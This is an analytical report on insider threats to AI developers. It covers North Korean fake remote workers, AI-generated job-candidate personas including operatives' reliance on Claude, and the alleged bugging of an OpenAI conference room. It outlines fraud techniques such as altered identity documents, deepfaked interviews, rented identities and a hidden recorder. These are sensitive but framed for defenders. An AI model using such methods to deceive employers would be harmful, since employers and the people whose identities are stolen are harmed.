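The method works only for remote jobs, because a helper's house has to pass for the employee's. The employer has to advertise often and for common skills, so that the cell can reuse a CV with small changes. Identity checks have to rely on documents and databases, which the cell could satisfy, rather than on meeting the person. Technology companies made 42.6 per cent of the offers, followed by consulting, healthcare and financial firms. The employers ranged from small app developers to Fortune 50 companies, so size and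 money alone did not stop the cell.

### How widespread the scheme is

The estimates come mostly from firms that sell protection, and each firm counts something different. The best-known is from CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025), which states that North Korean workers infiltrated more than 320 companies in the year to June 2025. It gives the rise as 220 per cent, which implies about 100 companies the year before. Elsewhere the report describes these as 320 incidents that CrowdStrike's threat hunters investigated. CrowdStrike thinks each worker probably holds three or four jobs at a time, so the incidents could involve only about 100 people. The count excludes companies that CrowdStrike does not protect, so the worldwide total must be higher. Some of the growth may come from employers becoming more suspicious.

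Okta followed more than 130 false identities and linked them to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. Half the organisations in its sample were outside the technology sector, and 27 per cent were outside the United States. The result is hard to check because Conant and Tilley keep part of their method secret to avoid warning the operatives. They acknowledge that some people who secretly hold several remote jobs look much like North Korean workers. Okta also has a commercial interest, since it sells products for verifying who is logging in. But the one cell that Nisos describes attended over three times as many interviews in less than a year, so Okta was right to call its sample small.

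Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, studied several groups of workers through their recorded calls, documents and traces on their computers. One group applied to over 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Its workers used at least 22 false identities and probably held jobs at ten or more organisations in AI, financial technology, IT services, media and the non-profit sector. Some passwords spelled "my mother" and the name of a mythical horse when typed on a Korean keyboard, and some users checked the time in Pyongyang. Recorded Future places these groups in China, with many members around Shenyang. Two of the internet addresses it lists also appear in Nisos's report. The two firms may have been watching some of the same people, or just people who used the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location, so their totals should not be added together.

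The jobs are no longer all in IT. Huntress, which sells monitoring to businesses, helped identify five likely North Korean workers at its customers during 2026, in IT, sales and marketing, and medical roles. Three worked for one Australian healthcare organisation, where two had supplied passport photographs taken eight minutes apart. Five people are too few to show a trend, and in four cases someone else had raised concerns before Huntress investigated. But Okta's much larger sample includes applications for finance and payment-processing jobs as well as programming.

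Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, roughly double its tally a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). At the Nisos cell's average rate, that many applications would produce fewer than two offers, though Amazon's checks may well be better than average. Endorsed, a start-up, told Fortune that half of all applications for remote IT jobs show patterns of North Korean fraud (Gerut, 2026, *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*). But these patterns don't prove who sent an application, and a young company has an obvious reason to publicise a large number.

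Governments have hired such workers too. In July 2026 Todd Hemmen, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, disclosed that the bureau had found a North Korean doing remote contract work inside an American federal agency, which he did not name, according to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*. In October South Korean police announced their first case at a South Korean company. *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (Park, 2026) reports that the suspect had done development work there since being hired in 2025. The following month suspected operatives were found to have worked for the government of British Columbia. The owner of a staffing firm that had been looking for the workers told Canadian HR Reporter that one candidate's CV had been "ideal for the situation".

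### Investigators who played along

Several researchers have got closer to the operatives by pretending to be useful to them. Heiner, of the Security Alliance, a non-profit that protects cryptocurrency projects, documented how the operatives had begun recruiting people themselves. They approach people outside North Korea, only some of whom know what they are joining, and take over their identities and accounts on freelance sites.

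For a study published in December 2025, the same researcher, Heiner García, set a trap with Mauro Eldritch of the security firm BCA LTD and with the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN. García posed as an American developer and let a recruiter take him on as a front man. The recruiter wanted his identity papers, Social Security number, email and LinkedIn accounts, and a laptop that was always on. The team supplied virtual machines made to look like a developer's laptops and recorded the activity on them. The operatives set up Google's remote desktop program, hid their location with the same VPN service as the Nisos cell, and used AI tools for filling in applications. Their tools were for taking over an identity and a computer and included no malware, as one would expect from people who want a salary.

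In the 2026 study, the same three organisations posed as an employer instead. They invented a cryptocurrency start-up, spent months recruiting suspected operatives, and hired some of them. A fake employer can observe what a worker does with legitimate access, which a fake front man cannot. Critical Start, itself a security vendor, considers the results, published that August, among the most detailed public records of this behaviour. However, operatives may be less careful at an unknown start-up than at a large company.

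Hayden McKenzie won the trust of a cell's members and was invited to two of its Slack workspaces. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows a recruit called Jasmine, who spoke good English but had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. Within days the cell gave Jasmine a false identity, a target for building online accounts over the next two or three weeks, and an interview with a client's chief executive. Jasmine was to work as a "caller", attending interviews and meetings while other operatives, already under contract to the same client, did the technical work. McKenzie also accuses an American staffing agency of acting as a front for the cell, but no court has tested the allegation.

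This is one investigator's account of one cell, but the specialised roles fit what Nisos saw. Flare's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat*, a study with IBM's security researchers, also describes timesheets for tracking applications and slide decks on how to land a job. Because the work is divided, a candidate who speaks fluently in a video interview may not write any of the code submitted after hiring.

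### Wages, theft and extortion

Nisos concluded that the cell wanted salaries more than stolen data. An employer that hires such a worker still funds a sanctioned state and may face legal trouble. But many North Koreans hired this way have done more than collect their wages.

Some North Korean workers have stolen directly from their employers. In June 2025 American prosecutors charged four North Koreans with taking cryptocurrency then worth more than $900,000 from a blockchain research firm in Atlanta and a Serbian cryptocurrency company. They had worked there for months before the thefts, long enough for their employers to trust them with the funds. In a second case announced the same day, the Justice Department said that an overseas accomplice had used a company laptop to reach files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including some containing export-controlled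 military technology. This is the closest documented case to theft from an AI developer, although the target was a defence company and the files were not model weights.

Others turn to extortion when an employer dismisses them. The security firm Secureworks described a contractor who copied company data almost immediately after starting work in 2024. The company dismissed the contractor for poor performance, then received emails demanding a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency to keep the data private. Members of the Nisos cell made similar threats, according to Rubrik. They said they would publish source code, sell their access to more capable attackers, or hold the company's intellectual property hostage. So even a cell that wanted wages kept, or claimed to have kept, copies of what it could reach. An employer who discovers a fake worker should therefore cut off access before raising dismissal.

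The FBI has also warned that workers might steal passwords and active login sessions to get into company systems from other devices, Greig reports. A worker who does this can keep reading an employer's files after returning the laptop. Japan's police had found North Korean IT workers and hackers sharing internet addresses, and Recorded Future (2026) separately found overlaps between the IT workers it tracked and a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job offers. Recorded Future thinks some people may do both kinds of work.

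Conant and Tilley see early signs that units responsible for spying and ransomware are using the workers' access. Police action and greater awareness have made it harder for the workers to earn wages by posing as ordinary employees, which could push them toward spying and ransomware too. Even a worker who came only for the salary may later become a threat, since North Korea can change their instructions at any time.

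### How well a frontier lab fits

Since mid-2023 Okta has seen a marked increase in North Korean workers' interviews at AI-focused organisations, a category that covers both companies that build AI and businesses that add it to existing products. Conant and Tilley think the workers are following the boom in AI jobs rather than setting out to collect AI secrets. The interviews do not show whether any of these organisations were frontier labs. Recorded Future's "Patrick" got a job at an AI company, but that label could cover anything from a lab to a small firm with a chatbot.

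A frontier lab is a poor target for the Nisos cell's method. It hires for fewer jobs than the thousands of companies in the cell's sample, usually wants people in an office at least part of the time, and has specialists ask the technical questions. In Okta's data, at most 10 per cent of candidates got past a first interview, and a research interview at a lab is harder than most. A cell that measures itself by applications sent has little reason to spend weeks preparing for one employer. China, not North Korea, is also the state most evidently seeking AI secrets. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology firms to groups linked to China, and describes theft of AI capabilities as a main aim. According to TechInformed, that ranking leaves out North Korea's fake workers because their numbers would have distorted it.

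But labs also hire software engineers, data specialists, and finance and support staff, and some of these jobs can be remote. Conant and Tilley warn that the rush to enlarge engineering teams can weaken screening across the AI sector. A lab's interviews for research jobs won't protect it from a fraudulent payroll clerk if it sends the laptop to whatever address a new recruit chooses and never meets that person.

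Suppliers are probably the easier way into a lab, because the lab's own checks on applicants do not cover the people a supplier sends. The worker at the federal agency was a contractor, the British Columbia case involved a staffing firm, and about a quarter of the companies targeted by the group Recorded Future described were in staffing and consulting. Outsourcing firms also appeared repeatedly in Okta's data.

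The harm a hired operative can do depends partly on what a new account can open. Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reports that the security firm Material Security found suspected workers starting jobs at companies where any new account could read sensitive files. A lab that restricts access to its weights and training methods would lose less, but access to internal meetings is harder to restrict. The operatives Recorded Future studied routinely recorded their video calls, including meetings at their employers, and a recorded meeting at a lab might contain a training method short enough to explain aloud. Recorded Future cannot rule out that placements at AI companies are already supplying North Korea with source code and internal conversations.

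## Job candidates created with AI: KnowBe4 in 2024, Claude in 2025

The cell that Nisos watched had software to write its CVs and AI tools to suggest answers during interviews. About a year earlier, in July 2024, another North Korean worker had got a job at the American company KnowBe4 with much less help, and the photograph is the only part of that application known to have come from AI. AI tools have since spread through the whole process, and a candidate may now be an AI-generated persona, meaning that AI has produced or altered the photo, CV, voice, video or answers. Two employers, KnowBe4 and Socure, have described in detail how they interviewed false candidates, but neither is a frontier lab. Anthropic and OpenAI have evidence from their own chatbots, which the impostors used.

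### KnowBe4's new engineer

KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to recognise online fraud, needed a software engineer for its internal AI team in 2024. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, gives the company's account of the hiring. KnowBe4 advertised the job, interviewed the candidate four times by video, checked references and ran a background check, which came back clear because the candidate had stolen the identity of a real person in the United States. KnowBe4 hired the candidate as a principal software engineer and sent them a Mac.

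The photo on the application was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4's staff still confirmed on the calls that the person on screen matched it, and Sjouwerman doesn't explain how. The forger may have worked the candidate's own face into the picture, or the candidate may have used a face filter on the calls. Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024) reported that month that many such applicants were already changing their voices or images with AI.

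The new engineer's laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. From 9:55 pm on 15 July, KnowBe4's security software raised a series of alerts, and the security team asked the engineer what was happening. The engineer claimed to be following a router guide to fix a slow connection, but was tampering with session history files, transferring potentially harmful files and running unauthorised software. The engineer had used a Raspberry Pi, a miniature computer, to download the malware. When the team suggested a call, the engineer was unavailable and later stopped replying. The team isolated the laptop at about 10:20 pm.

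KnowBe4 lost no data, and the worker gained no illegal access to its systems. The 25-minute response helped, as did a rule that keeps all new employees in a restricted area with no access to production systems, which limited this worker before anyone was suspicious. In a later white paper, *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere*, KnowBe4 admits that it was in some ways lucky. The company sells security training and has used the case in its publicity, but a security firm has little reason to invent such an embarrassing hiring mistake.

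Warning signs appeared before the laptop arrived. Sjouwerman admits that the candidate's names were inconsistent, the background check seemed inadequate and the company may not have vetted the references properly.

Employers can no longer count on catching a fake worker this way. KnowBe4's recruit put suspicious software on the laptop almost at once, but the Nisos cell controlled many of its laptops through small plug-in devices that need no software installed. Fake workers also now use AI to do the job itself, not just for the photograph, as Anthropic found in 2025.

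### Workers who relied on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described North Korean operatives who used its chatbot, Claude, to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies. They first had Claude invent a professional past, with a career story, technical projects and enough cultural knowledge to make it believable. They used it to tailor CVs and covering letters, prepare for technical interviews and get live help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to write code, answer reviewers' comments and take part in team conversations.

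Most of the activity came after hiring, as Anthropic judged about 80 per cent of it consistent with a current job. It classed 61 per cent as work on the visible part of websites and apps, 26 per cent as general programming and scripting, 3 per cent as server-side programming, and 10 per cent as interview preparation. Since programming made up 90 per cent in total, some of the code was probably written for tests and portfolios.

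Anthropic found the operatives completely dependent on AI, apparently unable to write code, fix bugs or send a professional message without it. The prompts Anthropic published are simulated, so they only illustrate the problem. In one, the user asks what an emoticon means, and in another what a colleague meant by the first picnic of the season.

This dependence matters because North Korea used to have to train every worker it sent, picking people young and teaching them for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. Each worker had to program well enough to satisfy an employer and write English well enough to pass as a colleague, so the number of graduates probably limited the number of workers. Claude supplied both skills. An operative could paste in a job advert and get a CV, or a test question and get an answer. Once hired, they could paste in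 a task and get code, or a reviewer's complaint and get a polite reply. Operatives still had to relay the messages and keep their cover stories straight, but that takes far less training. Anthropic thinks each operative can probably also hold several jobs at once now.

Anthropic could see what the operatives typed but not what their employers thought of the results. Its statement that they held jobs at Fortune 500 companies relies on public reporting, a qualification that Anthropic (2025) leaves out of the summary on its website. The sample is also skewed, because workers who can program without help have less reason to use Claude. Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025) reports that these workers are often exceptional at their jobs. When Google told one employer that a staff member was probably North Korean, the employer replied, "You guys better be right,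 because that is my best guy." That doesn't refute Anthropic, because an employer who sees only the finished code can't tell who or what wrote it.

Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion four months earlier. It studied the online services that facilitators use, facilitators being people outside North Korea who help the workers get and keep jobs. These services included chatbots, translation and transcription tools, and short courses in unfamiliar programming languages. Okta argues that such tools let people with minimal skills keep an engineering job for a few weeks or months, long enough to be profitable. But it could not see what anyone did after logging in, so its account of how people used each tool is partly guesswork.

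The work Anthropic saw was mostly ordinary web development, so the AI labs' evidence is much more relevant to their software jobs than to their research jobs.

Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its tools for matching new accounts against known signs of this activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and contains no case of employment fraud or of North Korean workers. This is poor evidence that the workers stopped using Claude, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, and this kind of fraud was familiar by then. The bans may have worked, or the workers may have switched to other models. The wider scheme continued, and in April Microsoft (2026) was still describing North Korean applicants who used stolen or invented identities and AI-assisted deception.

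### Photo, documents and online history

Measurements of how many fake candidates use each AI tool are hard to find. *Why Does the North Korean IT Worker Scheme Keep Working?*, by Nametag, a company that sells identity checks, cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. That forecast covers every kind of fake. The number of separate investigators who have come across a technique may be the best available guide to how common it is.

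Several reports describe North Korean IT workers using altered photos to apply for jobs. Besides KnowBe4's stock picture, Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after its label for these workers, describes AI tools that make their photos look more professional. Biometric Update reports that the security firm ESET found AI-altered pictures in online profiles and CVs. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft has seen the same AI-generated photo on several personas, so employers who compare applicants' pictures may notice the reuse.

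A persona can use a real person's face instead of an AI-generated one. Fortune (2025) reports that a group known as "the Bens" used the real identity of an American called Raney to get past background checks. They turned Raney's headshot black and white so that it would not resemble other pictures of Raney online, and added a false biography about software for tracking ambulances. Raney attended the video meetings.

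Microsoft has seen workers use an app called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents. The Nisos cell altered driving licences in much the same way, so at least two separate investigations have documented the method, though neither shows what share of workers use it. In what Fortune (2026) calls the Wang case, the identities came from background-check databases. An employer's screening firm may consult similar databases, and the forged details would then match its records.

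Other Americans rent out their identities, which may make forgery unnecessary. Fortune reports that some have even sat in offices pretending to work, so an employer that requires people to come in may still end up with a stand-in.

An online history is harder to fake quickly, because accounts need time to age. Socure, which sells identity verification, discovered this when it advertised for software developers. *‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta* (Gerut, 2025) describes a stream of impressive CVs that listed employers such as Amazon, Google and Netflix and claimed credit for those companies' most interesting products. Socure thinks several North Korean workers submitted them under dozens of personas.

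One applicant, "Anthony from Staten Island", claimed to have created an important chat application at Meta. Socure asked some of its staff who had worked at Meta at that time, and none of them knew Anthony. The email address and phone number had been linked to that name for only a few weeks, whereas most people's go back years. The cell that Hayden McKenzie infiltrated gave a recruit about the same amount of time to build accounts for a new identity. Anthony's LinkedIn profile matched the CV and carried an "Open to work" banner, but it had few connections, posts or likes.

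Anthony's history might have looked normal if the operatives had prepared the accounts a few years earlier. Thin histories have turned up elsewhere, and after the KnowBe4 case Sjouwerman listed a missing online footprint among the signs to look for. But many honest people, particularly those who avoid social media, would also look suspicious by that measure.

### The CV and the live interview

CVs are the easiest part of a job application to fake with AI, and this use is the best documented. OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to apparent employment scams in February 2025, in *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), and again that June (OpenAI, 2025). In both cases the behaviour resembled that of North Korean workers, but OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats*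 (2025), scripts running in a loop produced CVs to match particular job descriptions, with consistent work histories, education and references.

Okta found facilitators using services that test a CV against the software employers use to filter applications, then revise it until it scores better. It also saw them signing in to recruitment platforms designed for employers. Okta suspects, but did not observe, that they were posting fake vacancies to collect real applicants' CVs and learn which CVs the filtering software scores highly.

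Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, published in August 2026, of a smaller team that used all these tools and whose leader went by "Eagle Vision". In just over three months the team applied to more than 1,000 American and British companies and got at least nine offers, or roughly one for every 110 companies. The Nisos cell needed about 2,200 applications for each offer. The comparison is rough because one investigation counted companies and the other applications, but a gap of about twenty times suggests that success depends on more than the number of applications sent.

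Faking a face on a live call is harder than editing a photo, because the software has to redraw the face as the person moves and speaks. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* describes two candidates who attended interviews under the stolen identities of Mexican engineers, Mateo and Alfredo. Their filters visibly failed, and the first candidate's face looked heavily processed. ESET has found a more elaborate method, in which the worker feeds face-swapped video into the call. Voices are easier to change, and ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?* reports that three North Korean groups tracked by Microsoft use voice-changing software in remote interviews to disguise their accents.

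CrowdStrike considers it "very likely" that North Korean operatives use live deepfakes, according to Fortune (2025). Its investigators saw workers searching for face-swapping apps and paying premium prices for deepfake subscriptions. A convincing deepfake would let one good interviewee try for the same job several times as different people. Okta and the Wall Street Journal also report altered faces, so the practice is well established, but there are few public examples with footage. Interviewers also tend to notice only the bad fakes, so the known cases probably make the technique look clumsier than it is.

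There is some evidence that operatives don't fully trust the technique either. Nametag cites a manual, found by McKenzie, that offers Americans 20 per cent commission for the use of their identity and equipment, and 30 per cent if they also appear on live video calls. Operatives would have less reason to pay for a real face if a fake one always worked. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a fraud that similarly combined AI with paid people. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks in April 2026. The studio used a paid human when it needed a live video call to convince a user.

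Candidates also use AI to help them answer questions. In one of the Wall Street Journal's recordings, a worker asks ChatGPT for answers to software engineering questions just before an interview. Anthropic saw workers get help from Claude during coding tests, and Okta saw facilitators use services in which an AI agent conducts and critiques practice interviews. Okta thinks they may also use these rehearsals to check whether a deepfake looks convincing. Live prompting may well be common, since Nisos observed it too, but it is hard to detect on a video call.

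Anthony's interview at Socure may be an example of such help breaking down. For 20 minutes Anthony was charming and spoke fluently about the work at Meta, but lost the thread and became stilted when the interviewer moved on to two-part questions that needed further explanation. Nobody has shown that Anthony was using AI, and a candidate reciting a memorised script would have stumbled in the same place. Rivka Little, Socure's chief growth officer, recommends questions that expose scripted answers or the use of AI.

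### Honest candidates use AI too

Software companies sell many of these tools to ordinary job seekers. Okta cites services that promise applicants "AI Superpowers" to "outsmart employers' robots", and others that review their lighting and conversational manner in a recorded practice interview. Employers also use AI to filter CVs, and some use it to conduct first interviews. A CV written with AI is therefore weak evidence of fraud.

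A candidate who uses a chatbot to improve the wording of a true CV deceives nobody. One who secretly reads out a chatbot's answers in an interview misleads the employer about their ability, which is a good reason to reject them, but the employer still knows who they are and can check their history. A candidate with a false persona can get past vetting because the employer checks somebody else. For a lab worried about theft, this is by far the most serious of the three, and it can happen without AI, as Raney's case shows.

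Rejecting applications that sound like AI would be a poor defence. One of Anthropic's simulated prompts asks for a CV summary in simple English that avoids the words typical of AI. Such a rule would miss fraudsters who take that precaution and reject honest applicants who saw no need to hide a chatbot's help.

Superficial clues about a person are also unreliable. Anthony had an Italian-sounding surname and an accent that did not fit his Staten Island story, but Little warned employers against rejecting people for such mismatches. Many genuine applicants have them, and the operatives could choose names that suit their accents. Little also worried that extra hurdles would put off legitimate candidates.

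### Has an AI agent applied on its own?

A person was behind the application in each of these cases, from KnowBe4's engineer to the "Eagle Vision" team. The closest documented example of an AI applicant comes from Okta, which found that facilitators managing many personas at once used services whose AI agents fill in application forms and track candidates' progress. Okta could not see how closely anyone supervised the agents, but people still supplied the identities, and there is no sign that an agent chose to apply or took a job itself.

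An AI agent could already do several of the steps in getting and doing a job. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The bots used paid services to solve CAPTCHAs, read the confirmation emails and got through identity checks automatically. Many job applications require less than that. The invented people on the dating apps held text conversations without a human writing the replies, and Claude was already doing much of the daily work for the North Koreans whom employers had hired. An agent that applied alone would probably still need someone to appear on video, take delivery of the laptop and open a bank account, and North Korea already pays Americans to do all three.

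## The recording device at OpenAI in 2026

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI under his own name and with a genuine career behind him, unlike KnowBe4's engineer and the other North Korean workers, who got their jobs under false identities. In October 2026 the FBI arrested him on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a room where OpenAI's executives met. The case has not reached trial, and he is presumed innocent. It is one of the few public cases from inside a frontier lab, but most of what the public knows comes from prosecutors and defence lawyers, who each have a side to argue.

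### From the hiring to the arrest

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025, according to the Department of Justice press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarises the criminal complaint. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* describes him as a product team engineer, so he apparently built products rather than researching new models.

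On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. Someone had plugged it into a USB port behind the television, hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, possible deals and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room or attend those meetings.

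Forlini (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that OpenAI called the device sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a data transfer method meant to evade monitoring. The FBI's photograph shows the brand name of Seeed Studio, which sells electronic parts to hobbyists and engineers. OpenAI's description may still be right, because a cheap general-purpose circuit board can run sophisticated software.

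Investigators link Alfozan to the recorder partly through camera footage of him near the room on several dates before the discovery. The FBI says that between 24 and 30 September he used his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build, install and encrypt a recorder. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes requests for a "continuous audio recorder" that would save sound to a memory card. Other requests were for voice-activated recording and live listening through a web browser. He also allegedly asked a workplace tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms, their calendars, and where the leadership and outside partners met.

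On 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the recorder, a camera filmed Alfozan in the conference room, looking behind the television. At about the same time, security staff found a bag he had left in another room, containing his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Some outlets have misdescribed the image from 5 October, which has become the best-known picture of the case. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captions it as showing Alfozan planting the device, but the recorder was no longer there. The picture instead fits the allegation that he had come back for it.

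Prosecutors have since broadened their allegations, saying they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Dozens were reportedly recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

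If these allegations are true, the breach lasted much longer than the two days the recorder spent behind the television. A device installed on about 28 September cannot have recorded throughout the month, so somebody must have used another recorder or a phone. In the passages CNBC quotes, prosecutors do not say that the September recordings came from the executive room. Some may be of meetings Alfozan attended for his job, which would be less serious than bugging the company's leaders.

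### The charge

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with wiretapping, for allegedly using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He is not charged with espionage or stealing trade secrets. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, followed by three years of supervised release, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

A jury could convict him of wiretapping, the present charge, without deciding whom the recordings were for, so a conviction could leave the question of Saudi involvement open. Economic espionage, a separate offence, requires proof that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

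When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats", and Kash Patel, the FBI's director, described such work as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But the complaint alleges no spying, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) points out. In a filing of 18 October, prosecutors argued that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also warned that the investigation might lead to more serious charges, but in late November he still faced only one charge.

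### The Saudi contacts and the defence's replies

Prosecutors described the Saudi contacts in that October filing to persuade the court to keep Alfozan in jail until his trial. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. One message read "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan replied "100", according to Kanchwala in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing*. CNBC later reported that Alfozan was a venture partner at a Saudi venture capital firm, which lists a prince as a fellow partner. Nobody has accused the prince of anything, and the press reports do not identify him as the sender of the messages.

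Alfozan also had a one-way ticket to fly from San Francisco to Riyadh with his wife and infant son on 12 October. His wife reportedly told investigators that she and the child meant to move to Saudi Arabia permanently and that he would follow later. The day after the arrest, she and the child left on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. They flew business class, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay all of Alfozan's bail. Prosecutors described all this as apparent support from a foreign government, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) put the claim in its headline.

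Alfozan's lawyers said the trip was for his parental leave of about two months, which the couple planned to spend in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview in November. The lawyers also found that 96 of the 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021 were one-way.

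The booking count is good evidence against the suspicion that a one-way ticket meant he was fleeing, but it does not address what his wife reportedly told investigators about moving for good. He bought the ticket before the investigation began, so he was not running from it. The purchase date is weaker evidence about whether he planned to take recordings with him. The lawyers counted their two weeks back from 28 September, and the files that prosecutors later described come from throughout that month. If prosecutors are right about the files, he may have already been recording when he bought the ticket.

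The job offers are harder to interpret. Saudi Arabia has an obvious reason to offer work to a Saudi citizen who builds AI products at OpenAI, and an engineer may answer such offers politely, or even enthusiastically, without doing anything wrong.

### Detention, release and the attempt to reverse it

On 19 October Alex Tse, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, refused to release Alfozan because he might flee. Alfozan's lawyer, William Pernik, had offered home confinement and a bond of about $1 million, nearly all of his client's assets. Tse doubted that these terms would keep Alfozan from fleeing, since Saudi Arabia could repay him the lost money. He asked whether the consulate would pay even a $10 million bail, and compared its offer to a blank check.

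The court later set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). In November another defence lawyer, David Rizk, asked again for Alfozan's release. Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly assumed their investigation was complete.

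Prosecutors also relied on the audio files. These may be compatible with the defence's claim about trade secrets, though they seem to contradict it. A recording of a confidential discussion shows that somebody had the information, but not that he passed it on or meant to use it, and prosecutors went no further than "may be trade secrets".

On 24 November Tse changed his mind. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he told the court, adding that the government did not have one. He set a bond of $1 million. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The guarantee partly addresses Tse's earlier worry, because the friends would also lose money if Alfozan fled. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

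Tse's remark shows that, more than six weeks after the arrest, prosecutors had not persuaded him that any spying took place. It is not a finding about what happened at OpenAI, because he was deciding whether Alfozan would turn up for trial.

On 25 November the Justice Department asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release. Its lawyers argued that his contacts with Saudi officials gave him as much reason to leave the country as he had in October. This argument was about flight risk and did not depend on new evidence of spying. KQED published its report before the hearing, which was due at 1 pm on 3 December, so the report does not include the outcome.

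### Placed, recruited or acting alone

A jury has yet to decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder. If he did, he could have been a placed insider, a recruited insider, or someone acting for himself. Investigators would tell these apart mainly by dates, money and the path the recordings took.

| Evidence | Placed before hire | Recruited after hire | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request for OpenAI's secrets | Before July 2025 | After July 2025 | None |
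| Application to OpenAI | An outsider suggests or supports it | His own decision | His own decision |
| Payment or promised reward | May start before the job | Starts after an approach | None from an outsider |
| Recordings | Go to the outsider | Go to the outsider | Stay with him, or serve his own business |

The published evidence doesn't support the first reading well. Alfozan came to the United States in about 2011, several years before OpenAI existed, so nobody can have sent him there to join it. He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016, worked at Meta for five years and then joined a start-up. He also graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, the year OpenAI hired him. A state could have approached him before he applied, but prosecutors have not publicly described any such approach. The messages from the royal family member also count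 against the first reading, because a state with an agent inside OpenAI would normally want him to stay, and this person wanted him to come home.

The alleged methods do not suggest much training either. According to the FBI, he asked a chatbot how to build a recorder about four days before one was placed behind the television, and he left a second one in a bag with his wallet. In RAND's description of candidate placement, by contrast, the state trains its agent before helping him apply.

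Recruitment after hiring fits the Saudi contacts better. The messages could be the kind of attractive proposal that RAND warns spies often begin with. Prosecutors also say that government officials attended meetings in the room around the time the device was installed, and a foreign state would want to hear those meetings. But the room regularly hosted sensitive meetings, so the timing could be a coincidence. The public evidence includes a job offer, but no request for information, payment for it or delivery of it.

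Most of the Saudi help came after the arrest. It shows that Saudi officials cared what happened to Alfozan and his family, but not that they had directed him beforehand. A consulate may help a citizen in serious trouble abroad even if he never worked for the state. The military official who paid for the tickets is harder to explain, and prosecutors have not said publicly how he was connected to the family.

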